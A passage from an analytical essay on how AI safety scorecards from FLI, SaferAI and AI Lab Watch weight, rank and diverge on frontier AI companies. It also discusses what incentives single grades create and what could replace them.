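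A more informative version would use weights that people hold. A publisher could ask 50 specialists for weights and report how many of the 50 sets put each company first. Readers could still dispute the choice of specialists, but each weighting counted would be one that a specialist could defend.

### Varying the weights, the formula and the scores together

A composite score depends on other choices besides its weights. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (2005), Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed a way to test many choices together and applied it to the United Nations' technology achievement index, which ranks countries. Paruolo and colleagues say this kind of global analysis covers all the sources of uncertainty in building a composite.

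In uncertainty analysis, the analyst lists the choices that could reasonably have been made differently, such as the weights, the formula, the scale and which indicators to include. A computer then picks a random option for each choice, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain each company's position is.

Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much each choice contributes to the spread in results. It applies the measure *S*, which Paruolo and colleagues use for domains, to each choice. *S* is the share of the variance in a result, such as one company's lead over another, that would disappear on average if everyone agreed on that choice. A second measure, the total effect, also includes the choice's interactions with the others, which are effects that appear only when several choices change together.

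A small example with SaferAI's scores shows how this works. It takes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and varies three things:

- **Weights:** governance gets 15% or 35%, with the rest split equally.
- **Formula:** an arithmetic or a geometric mean.
- **Scores:** Anthropic's governance score is 5 points lower or higher than the published 49%, as if the scorers had been stricter or more generous.

| Governance weight | Anthropic's governance score | Lead, arithmetic mean | Lead, geometric mean |
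|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44% | −1.48 | −2.66 |
| 15% | 54% | +0.02 | −1.72 |
| 35% | 44% | +0.98 | −0.36 |
| 35% | 54% | +4.48 | +2.09 |

Anthropic leads in four of the eight cases, one of them by almost nothing. Its lead has a variance of 4.69 across the eight cases. Averaging the four leads at each weight gives −1.46 at 15% and +1.80 at 35%. These two averages have a variance of (3.26 / 2)² = 2.66, so the weights account for 2.66 / 4.69 = 57% of the total variance. The same calculation gives 23% for the scores and 15% for the formula.

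The remaining 5% comes from interactions, mostly because a higher governance score helps Anthropic more when governance has more weight. A test that changes one thing at a time would miss this.

In this example, fixing the governance weight would reduce uncertainty about the company order more than fixing the formula or the score would. But each factor's share of the variance depends on the options chosen. If the governance weight varied only between 23% and 27%, its share would be much smaller. A publisher who ran the full method would have to explain why each range was reasonable, and that explanation might be as useful to readers as the result.

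### Rounding and disagreement among reviewers

SaferAI rounds its domain scores to whole percentages, so each difference between two companies could be off by up to one point. The 19% break-even weight for governance could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 25%. Either extreme would require an unlikely combination of rounding errors, and the true figure is probably within two or three points of 19%. Even so, rounding makes it pointless to argue about whether governance should have a weight of 18% or 20%.

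Rounding can't reverse a one-point lead, but a tie could hide a small deficit. Anthropic's dominance over Google DeepMind and xAI depends on a tie, since all three score 21% for risk analysis. Even if Anthropic is slightly behind in that domain, only Anthropic or OpenAI can come first, because OpenAI clearly beats Google DeepMind and xAI in every domain.

Disagreement among FLI's reviewers is a larger problem, because outsiders can't see the individual grades. Five people seem to have graded governance in December 2025. If one of them had graded Meta a full letter higher, Meta's overall score would have risen by 1.0 / 5 / 6 = 0.033, enough to pass Z.ai. Reversing Anthropic's 0.36-point lead over OpenAI would have taken eleven changes of that size.

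As a rough calculation, suppose five reviewers grade every domain and their grades for a company vary independently, with a standard deviation of half a point after adjusting for some reviewers being stricter with every company. Each composite then averages 30 grades, and the difference between two companies' composites has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 / √30 = 0.13. The gaps between xAI, Z.ai and Meta in December were all smaller than that. The gap between Google DeepMind and xAI was 0.90, about seven times the standard deviation.

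FLI could replace this guess with real figures, without naming any reviewers, by publishing the spread of grades in each domain or by recalculating the ranking with each reviewer left out in turn. Stelling and colleagues give their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the results change.

The tests also leave the weights within domains alone. Outsiders could vary SaferAI's published weights, but not those that FLI's reviewers apply.

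### Robust and fragile comparisons

In the table below, "fixed" means that no weights can reverse the order of two companies. "Robust" means that no change to a single domain's weight reverses the order unless it gives one domain more than half the total weight. "Fragile" means that moving fewer than ten percentage points of weight can reverse the order, and "moderate" covers the cases in between. The labels describe only the effect of weights, so a robust order can still change with a different formula or different scores.

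| Scorecard | Comparison | What would reverse it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Anthropic or OpenAI in first place | Nothing | Fixed |
| FLI, December 2025 | Anthropic in first place | Nothing | Fixed |
| FLI, December 2025 and July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest | Nothing | Fixed |
| FLI, July 2026 | Anthropic above OpenAI | Risk assessment above 57% or more | Robust |
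| FLI, December 2025 | OpenAI above Google DeepMind | Current harms above 51% | Robust |
| FLI, July 2026 | OpenAI above Google DeepMind | Current harms or information sharing above 56% or more | Robust |
| FLI, July 2026 | Meta above xAI | Existential safety above 57% or more | Robust |
| FLI, July 2026 | Meta above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Current harms above a threshold between 38% and 49% | Moderate |
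| AI Lab Watch | Anthropic above Google DeepMind | Planning above 39%, from 6% | Moderate |
| AI Lab Watch | Google DeepMind above OpenAI | Risk information sharing above 23%, from 8% | Moderate |
| SaferAI | G42 above Meta | Governance below 14%, from 25% | Moderate |
| SaferAI | Anthropic above OpenAI | Governance below 19%, from 25% | Fragile |
| SaferAI | Meta above Google DeepMind | Risk treatment above 32%, from 25% | Fragile |
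| FLI, December 2025 | xAI above Meta | Current harms above 24%, from 16.7% | Fragile |
| FLI, December 2025 | Z.ai above Meta | Current harms above 21%, from 16.7% | Fragile |
| AI Lab Watch | Meta above xAI | More than three points of weight moved from safety research to information sharing | Fragile |

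## Why scorecards rank the same companies differently

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to the figures Stelling and colleagues list alongside their own. FLI has ranked Google DeepMind above Meta in all four editions of its scorecard.

Differences in domain weights can't explain why SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch and FLI's December 2025 index do the reverse. On AI Lab Watch and in FLI's index, Google DeepMind scores at least as high as Meta in every domain, so no weights would put Meta ahead in either. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind would lead if risk treatment had about a third of the weight, but even with all the weight on risk treatment, it would lead by only 7 points.

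### Promises and practice

SaferAI says its ranking differs because it scores only the commitments in companies' safety frameworks, while the other two scorecards also count things like published research and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results). According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models risks and more detailed about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in July 2025 that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports didn't take into account all of the company's safety work.

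Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings depended heavily on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists scores and weights that match SaferAI's criteria and appear to be SaferAI's own from that month. Meta got 69% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind got 25%. Risk modelling made up 40% of a domain that counted for a quarter of the total, so the 44-point gap added 0.4 × 0.25 × 44 = 4.4 points to Meta's lead, which was only 2 points overall. Without its published threat scenarios, which describe, for example, how an attacker might use AI to break into a well-protected company network, Meta would probably have ranked below Google DeepMind.

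On AI Lab Watch, most of Google DeepMind's lead comes from work that SaferAI doesn't score. The lead is 16.4 points when recalculated from the July 2025 domain scores. Risk assessment, mostly model testing, accounts for 0.27 × 28 = 7.6 points, and safety research accounts for 0.14 × 28 = 3.9. SaferAI gives companies credit for promising to run tests but not for running them.

So the explanation fits AI Lab Watch well. It fits FLI less well, because FLI's safety frameworks domain has the same four headings as SaferAI's whole scorecard. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.45 there and Meta 1.62. Google DeepMind's overall lead was 0.98 points. Two recalculations show what would happen if FLI had been more like SaferAI in one respect at a time:

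- **Scoring only safety frameworks:** the lead would be 2.45 − 1.62 = 0.83.
- **Keeping all six domains but scoring the two companies level on safety frameworks,** roughly as SaferAI does: the lead would be 5.04 / 6 = 0.84.

Either change alone leaves Google DeepMind well ahead. FLI and SaferAI disagree about these two companies because they assess different things and also judge the same documents differently.

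The judgements may differ partly because SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. FLI's panel had almost exactly this complaint about Meta. It praised Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive but thought the trigger for safeguards was set too high.

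Timing may also explain some of the difference. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave both companies a D+ for safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published an expanded framework that September, and FLI's panel gained two members before the December grades. SaferAI raised Google DeepMind's score for risk identification from 17% to 22%, but the company's total stayed at 20%.

### Five companies on three scorecards

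Only five companies appear on all three scorecards. July 2025 is the best month for comparing the scorecards, because FLI and SaferAI published their results on the same day and Stein-Perlman had updated AI Lab Watch four days earlier. The table ranks only these five companies against each other.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (C+) | 1st (35%) | 1st (27%) |
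| OpenAI | 2nd (C) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (C-) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
| xAI | 4th (D) | 5th (18%) | 5th (3%) |
| Meta | 5th (D) | 3rd (22%) | 4th (5%) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies, and *d* for the difference between a company's two ranks, it is

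*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The FLI and SaferAI ranks differ by one place for Google DeepMind, one for xAI and two for Meta, so Σ*d*² = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The other correlations are 0.80 between FLI and AI Lab Watch and 0.70 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

Five companies are too few for even these fairly high correlations to show much. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a correlation of at least 0.70 with any given order, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 12% of the time. It would produce one of at least 0.80 about 7% of the time.

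The correlations also depend heavily on which companies are in the sample. Leaving out Anthropic, which every scorecard ranks first, lowers the two 0.70 correlations to 0.40. Adding DeepSeek, which comes last on both FLI's scorecard and AI Lab Watch, raises their correlation from 0.80 to 0.89. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so SaferAI's 2-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind counts as much as the 16-point gap on AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI had ranked those two companies in the opposite order, both of its correlations would have been 0.90.

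It is more informative to look at the pairs. Five companies make ten pairs, and the three scorecards agree on seven. On each of the other three, a different scorecard is the odd one out:

| Pair | Majority order | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Google DeepMind ahead | SaferAI |
| Meta and xAI | Meta ahead | FLI |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | OpenAI ahead | AI Lab Watch |

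No scorecard is generally eccentric, at least for these companies.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

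Two agencies can disagree about a company for three reasons:

- **Scope:** they assess different things. One agency might include lobbying while the other doesn't.
- **Measurement:** they assess the same thing with different indicators or judgements. One might assess labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each thing should count.

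To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's score for each company in each category. They then used regression to estimate the category weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. This let them treat all six agencies the same way, whether or not an agency disclosed its formula.

For any company, the gap between agencies *a* and *b* then splits into three parts. Let *x* be a score in a category that both agencies cover, *w* an agency's weight for that category, and *w*\* a compromise weight estimated from both agencies together. Adding up over the categories,

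- scope = *a*'s points from categories that only *a* covers − *b*'s points from categories that only *b* covers
- measurement = Σ(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)*w*\*
- weight = Σ*x*ₐ(*w*ₐ − *w*\*) − Σ*x*ᵦ(*w*ᵦ − *w*\*)

Across all the companies and pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Agreeing on weights alone would therefore have left most of the divergence in place.

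Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it higher in other categories than the other agencies' scores would suggest. An analyst's general impression of a company may affect the individual scores, or the agency's usual way of scoring may favor some companies.

### Does this carry over to AI companies?

No one seems to have done the same analysis for AI scorecards, and the five companies the scorecards have in common are far too few for the regression. But the published domain scores allow a rougher test on the three disputed pairs.

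The scorecards rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently mainly because of scope and measurement, but weights matter much more for Meta and xAI. FLI's scorecard puts xAI ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch puts Meta ahead, but only because it gives more weight to safety research, where Meta leads by 28 points, than to information sharing, where xAI leads by 28 points. If AI Lab Watch raised the weight on information sharing from 8% to one sixth, the weight FLI gives its broader domain of that name, and kept its other weights in proportion, the weight on safety research would fall to 12.7%. xAI would then lead by 28 × (0.167 − 0.127) = 1.1 points.

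Even if FLI had given information sharing only 8% in July 2025, xAI would still have led Meta by 0.06 points, because it scored a full point higher on governance. AI Lab Watch has no governance domain, so that part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the scorecards cover.

Weighting explains only part of the difference in how scorecards rank OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind leads by 3.6 points on AI Lab Watch, and raising the weight on information sharing to one sixth would cut that lead to 1.5 points. FLI also scores governance, where OpenAI was 0.7 points ahead in July 2025.

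So weight probably explains more of the disagreement about how AI companies rank than the ESG figure of 6% suggests. The two results don't conflict, since Berg and colleagues measured the size of the gaps between ratings, and a small change in scores can reverse the order of two companies that are nearly level. Scope may also explain more of the disagreement here than it does for ESG ratings, because the ESG agencies all set out to cover roughly the same subject, while SaferAI deliberately assesses one type of document.

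Measurement and weighting are also hard to separate in FLI's grades, because its reviewers set their own weights within each domain. If a reviewer preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's because safeguards seemed more important than risk modelling, the reviewer would be disagreeing with SaferAI about weights. But outsiders see only the domain grade, so a decomposition by domain would count the disagreement as a difference in measurement.

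#### Shared evidence

The AI scorecards also reuse each other's evidence, which should make them agree more than if each had collected its own. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks. For its existential safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of published technical safety research, adding newer papers and companies that AI Lab Watch didn't cover.

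With even weights within domains, safety frameworks (16.7%) and technical safety research (4.2%) make up 20.9% of FLI's grade, and that portion draws on work done for the other two scorecards. All three scorecards also depend on what companies choose to publish.

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence when they share source material. If SaferAI's researchers overlook a commitment in a company's framework and FLI's reviewers rely on the same extracts, the company will score lower on both, and a reader may take the second low score as confirmation of the first.

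Scorecards that share evidence can still give different scores. The table compares SaferAI's results with the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | FLI, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.55 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.45 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.62 | 21% |
| xAI | 1.50 | 16% |

With the scope matched, the rank correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.70 for FLI's overall order that December. The scorecards no longer disagree about Meta and xAI, but they still disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. This remaining disagreement is surprisingly large given the shared headings. FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI, while SaferAI scores it 13 points lower than OpenAI.

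Part of the reason could be that FLI's experts can grade several domains, so those impressed by Google DeepMind's research may have read its framework more generously. FLI could check this by comparing framework grades from reviewers who saw only the framework evidence with those from reviewers who saw all the evidence.

### When SaferAI changed its own scope

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, covered everything companies had made public, including research papers and system cards. Anthropic led with 2.2 out of 5, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI got 0 (Chow, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, 2024). In July 2025, SaferAI scored only the companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind lost second place to OpenAI and fell behind Meta, although it had scored twice as high as Meta in 2024 (Semafor,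 *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. And model cards vary too much in depth, even within one company, to be scored consistently.

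SaferAI gives the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended red teaming (testing for dangers nobody has listed in advance) in a 2022 paper. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, SaferAI can't tell whether the company still does it. In the July 2025 scores, Anthropic got 0% for identifying unknown risks, which counted for 20% of its domain and so 5% of the total score. A score of 50% would have added 2.5 points to Anthropic's total, more than its 2-point lead over OpenAI.

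Google DeepMind probably fell partly because its research stopped counting, which fits what Campos said about the company. But other things changed at the same time. SaferAI told TIME that its method had become more detailed, and that this accounted for some of the differences. It had also added a governance domain, which is Google DeepMind's weakest. Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 70 / 3 = 23.3% in SaferAI's latest table. Governance can't explain why OpenAI is ahead, however, because OpenAI outscores Google DeepMind in all four domains.

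The companies had also changed their policies. xAI had published almost nothing on risk management in 2024, so its rise from 0% to 18% must largely reflect a new document. Meta rose from 14% to 22%. Anthropic's score fell partly because, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, it had removed commitments on insider threats that would have applied to models that capable. OpenAI had rewritten its framework in April 2025.

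SaferAI's narrower scope probably doesn't fully explain the reversal in its ranking, because the same reversal occurred in the Future of Life Institute's index, which kept a broad scope throughout. The institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, by 1.55 to 1.32. By July 2025, OpenAI was ahead, according to Hardin's (2025) *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*.

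But this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because FLI had also revised its indicators and uses SaferAI's work for one domain. Google DeepMind's earlier lead over OpenAI in FLI's index came mostly from current harms, where it had a C+ and OpenAI a D+. Both had a D- for safety frameworks. SaferAI doesn't score current harms, so the two reversals may have had different causes.

SaferAI could separate changes in the companies' documents from changes in its own method by scoring the documents from October 2024 with its 2025 criteria. Any difference between those scores and the published 2025 scores would come from the documents, and the rest of the change since 2024 would come from the method. Statistical agencies do something similar when they revise an index, calculating it both ways for an overlapping period. Without this rescoring, a reader can tell that Google DeepMind's written commitments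 scored worse than OpenAI's in 2025, but not whether, or how much, Google DeepMind's risk management had slipped since 2024.

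## What a single grade rewards, and what can replace it

Scorecards are meant to change what companies do, so it matters which changes they reward. A company that wants a better grade as cheaply as possible will compare improvements by their return:

return = *w* × *g* / *c*

Here *w* is the share of the composite that an improvement affects, *g* is the number of points it gains there, and *c* is its cost. None of these measures how much safer the improvement makes anyone.

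### Cheap points and expensive ones

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Of the 19 suggestions for individual companies, 13 involved publishing something or being more open. FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Some suggestions would take more than modest effort, such as rebuilding OpenAI's safety teams. Finally, FLI asked every company for a first plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the advanced AI it hopes to build.

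Google DeepMind scored 1.76 overall in that edition, with 1.00 for governance and 0.77 for existential safety. Suppose reviewers weighted the five governance indicators evenly, and publishing the policy raised its transparency indicator from an F to an A and its quality indicator from an F to a B. Governance would rise by (4.0 + 3.0) / 5 = 1.4 points. Suppose also that a credible plan for controlling advanced AI persuaded reviewers to raise the whole existential safety domain to a B (3.0). The costs below are invented, and the second may be far too low, since nobody knows how to write such a plan.

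| Improvement | Gain in the domain | Gain overall | Cost in staff-months | Overall gain per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | 1.4 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.078 |
| Produce a credible control plan | 2.23 | 0.37 | 2,400 | 0.00015 |

The policy returns about 500 times as much per staff-month as the plan. The two would return the same only if existential safety had a weight of about 99%. With a weight of *w* on that domain and the rest split evenly, the policy returns 0.28(1 − *w*) / 3 per staff-month and the plan returns 2.23*w* / 2,400.

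Easy points are limited, since a company can publish its policy only once. But an average still lets a company raise its grade a long way before it has to improve in existential safety, the hardest domain. With an A (4 points) in each of the other five domains and a zero for existential safety, it would score 20 / 6 = 3.33, a B+. Requiring a minimum score for existential safety would prevent this.

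Easy improvements can also be good ones. A whistleblowing policy that takes a lawyer three months to write might prevent a disaster, and a company would be foolish not to start there. The incentive is harmful only when the points are badly out of proportion to the safety gained, for instance when a more detailed document offsets a weaker promise in the score.

This may have happened in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers praised the detail in Anthropic's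 framework and Meta's work on how threats could develop, and that praise can outweigh a weakened or dropped pledge when scores are averaged. The panel had also changed slightly, and Anthropic needed only 0.05 more points for a B-.

### Have companies responded?

The clearest change is in who answers FLI's survey:

| Edition | Answered | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 of 6 | xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
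| July 2025 | 3 of 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

In the first edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered the transparency grade of any company that didn't engage by one grade step, and openly described this as an incentive. OpenAI answered the next survey, but FLI had also cut it from 85 questions to 34, so OpenAI may instead have answered because the survey was less of a burden.

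The rise from three to five is harder to dismiss, because FLI asked the same questions in both 2025 surveys and gave companies about the same time to answer. The direct reward for answering had also shrunk. In July, answering was one of six information sharing indicators, so at even weights going from an F to an A on it added 4.0 / 36 = 0.11 points to the overall score. By December it was one of ten, and the same improvement added 0.07. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have cared more about the row in FLI's main table that shows who responded, or about the credit their answers could earn elsewhere. Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy, but according to FLI, its survey answers earned it the panel's best assessment that December for the quality of its whistleblowing arrangements.

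Max Tegmark, FLI's cofounder, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. That is plausible, but Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success. A company's account of a decision it made because of a grade would be much better evidence, but none seems to be public. Mistral, which came last, responded by objecting that the index penalises companies that release their model parameters.

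#### The whistleblowing policies

In July 2025, FLI advised four companies to publish a whistleblowing policy. A year later, only Anthropic had done so. The other three may have cared little about the points, or they may have thought publishing too risky, since a published policy exposes a company to criticism and perhaps to lawsuits. The Information reported that one unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter to campaigners who had asked AI companies to publish their policies.

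Those campaigners make it hard to credit FLI even for Anthropic's decision. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, launched its campaign the same month that FLI gave its advice, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. Anthropic wrote in its answers to FLI's autumn survey that it expected to share more "in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and it published the policy that December. The survey gave Anthropic an occasion to say so, but Anthropic may have decided to publish for other reasons.

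The points can't have been much of an incentive either. Anthropic's governance score rose from 2.82 in December to a B (at least 3.0 but below 3.3) in July. Even if the policy accounted for the whole rise, it would have added between 0.03 and 0.08 to the overall score, which still fell by 0.01.

OpenAI's policy is a poor example of a company responding to grades, because FLI itself attributes the policy's publication to press reports about restrictive agreements with departing staff.

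#### Grades or laws?

New rules reward some of the same practices as the scorecards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists publishing the whistleblowing policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture, in a passage the Future of Life Institute (2025) included in its grading sheet. California's SB 53 extends existing whistleblower protections to reports about catastrophic risks (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

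Safety frameworks are the clearest case of companies responding to law. Anthropic said it was publishing a compliance framework because SB 53 requires one. It was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). FLI also linked the updated frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. A better grade for a safety framework is therefore weak evidence that grades work.

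Answering FLI's survey is better evidence because no law requires it, but it is also the response that matters least for safety. A stronger test would compare graded and ungraded companies that face the same laws, such as SB 53, which applies to large frontier developers whether or not FLI grades them. If the graded companies adopted a practice before similar ungraded ones did, and the law didn't require it, the grade would be a more likely cause. With so few companies, even this would be suggestive at best.

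### What ratings did in other industries

In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The effect came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. This fits the return formula well and suggests that ratings may work best alongside regulation.

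Other studies found that ratings can redirect effort. When the US government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes in 2002, the homes improved on those measures and got worse on unpublished ones, according to Susan Feng Lu. A more worrying example comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that doctors and hospitals had responded by avoiding sicker patients, who then had worse outcomes.

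The best-known success story for public grades has not held up. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that this had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Using better data, Daniel Ho and colleagues found in 2019 that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and that neighbouring counties that made no such change saw the same fall afterwards.

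Researchers could check these ratings against records of pollution or deaths. Nobody can do that for catastrophic AI risk, so a company could shift its effort towards whatever a scorecard measures without anyone noticing the harm. The closest substitutes for such records are safety benchmarks, but one of FLI's reviewers warned in December 2025 that they are narrow and that companies sometimes game them.

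### What the press printed

If readers saw only the overall grade, companies would have little reason to worry about one bad domain, but news coverage has also singled out existential safety. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Fortune's article on the December 2025 index, put the existential safety grades before the overall ones. In July 2026, Axios named existential safety as the weakest area but reported only the companies' overall grades.

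In August, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the overall result in its headline but also gave all nine companies' grades for existential safety and some of Anthropic's other domain grades. It warned business readers that the scores are "not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use. None of the three articles mentioned that the six domains count equally.

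FLI's December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), didn't give any company's grade in its text. It focused on the gap between the leaders and the rest, and on the lack of plans for controlling advanced AI. Three articles and a press release are a small sample, but they suggest that journalists can write a story without an overall grade if one domain is bad enough.

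### Domain grades without a total

The simplest alternative is to publish only the domain grades. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, goes further and compares companies' policies element by element. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a middle course, in which evaluators grade a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria.

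Zach Stein-Perlman faced this choice when he relaunched AI Lab Watch in May 2025. He had doubts about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, there were "so many of them on the website", since the design seemed to emphasise the scores. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information, that more conservative alternatives wouldn't, and that he didn't know of "a great way to deemphasize them while preserving their value".

 

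The category scores would convey most of that information even without a total.

The drawback is that many readers want a ranking, and domain grades supply only part of one. The July 2026 grades are enough to rank at least 18 of the 36 pairs of companies. For the rest, readers have to weigh the domains themselves. Many would average the letters, which would bring back equal weights without anyone taking responsibility for them. A comparison with no grades, like METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), avoids this but puts less pressure on any one company.

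### A range of ranks

A publisher could also replace each company's rank with the range of ranks it gets under several reasonable weightings. The US National Research Council did something similar for doctoral programmes in 2010. The table shows these ranges for FLI's December 2025 scores under 13 weightings: the published one, six that each leave out one domain, and six that each double one domain's weight.

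| Company | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 4–7 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4–6 |
| Meta | 6 | 4–8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8 | 7–8 |

Meta comes fourth if current harms count double and last if safety frameworks don't count. Without safety frameworks, its scores add up to 4.97 (6.59 − 1.62), below Alibaba Cloud's 5.31 (5.86 − 0.55).

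The ranges show at a glance which ranks change little under different weightings. But they depend on which weightings the publisher tries, and a company whose range is 4th to 8th will advertise 4th place. The ranges also don't reduce the incentive to pursue the points that are easiest to earn.

### Letting readers set the weights

When the first AI Lab Watch appeared in 2024, a commenter asked for a way to try other weights, such as more for alignment research. Stein-Perlman offered to make a simple spreadsheet. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on 11 topics such as housing, health and income, has a more polished tool for this. Visitors rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 5, and the order of the countries changes with their ratings.

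This suits a subject on which people disagree about values. Someone who cares mainly about present-day harms can see what follows from that priority without persuading FLI. Readers would also quickly learn that some positions hardly ever change.

Most visitors, however, will probably leave the sliders unchanged, so the publisher's default weights will still determine the ranking they see. Those who do move the sliders will be rating each domain's importance in the abstract, not deciding how many points in one domain should make up for a point lost in another. A company could also share a link to the settings that make it look best. On FLI's scorecard, readers could adjust only the weights between domains.

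### Separate grades for catastrophic risk and current harms

With two grades, the publisher would not have to decide how many points of one concern are worth a point of the other. In the recalculation below, the catastrophic risk grade is the average of FLI's December 2025 scores for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. For Anthropic, that is (3.18 + 2.65 + 1.22) / 3 = 2.35. Letter grades are rounded down, following FLI's practice.

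| Company | Published overall | Catastrophic risk | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.35 (C+) | 2.43 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.18 (C) | 1.77 (C-) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.09 (C) | 2.10 (C) |
| xAI | D | 1.03 (D) | 0.57 (F) |
| Z.ai | D | 0.90 (D-) | 1.00 (D) |
| Meta | D | 1.04 (D) | 1.33 (D+) |
| DeepSeek | D | 0.52 (F) | 1.67 (D+) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.52 (F) | 1.43 (D+) |

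xAI and DeepSeek both got a D overall, but xAI fails on current harms and DeepSeek fails on catastrophic risk. A customer worried about abusive images and a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know which was which.

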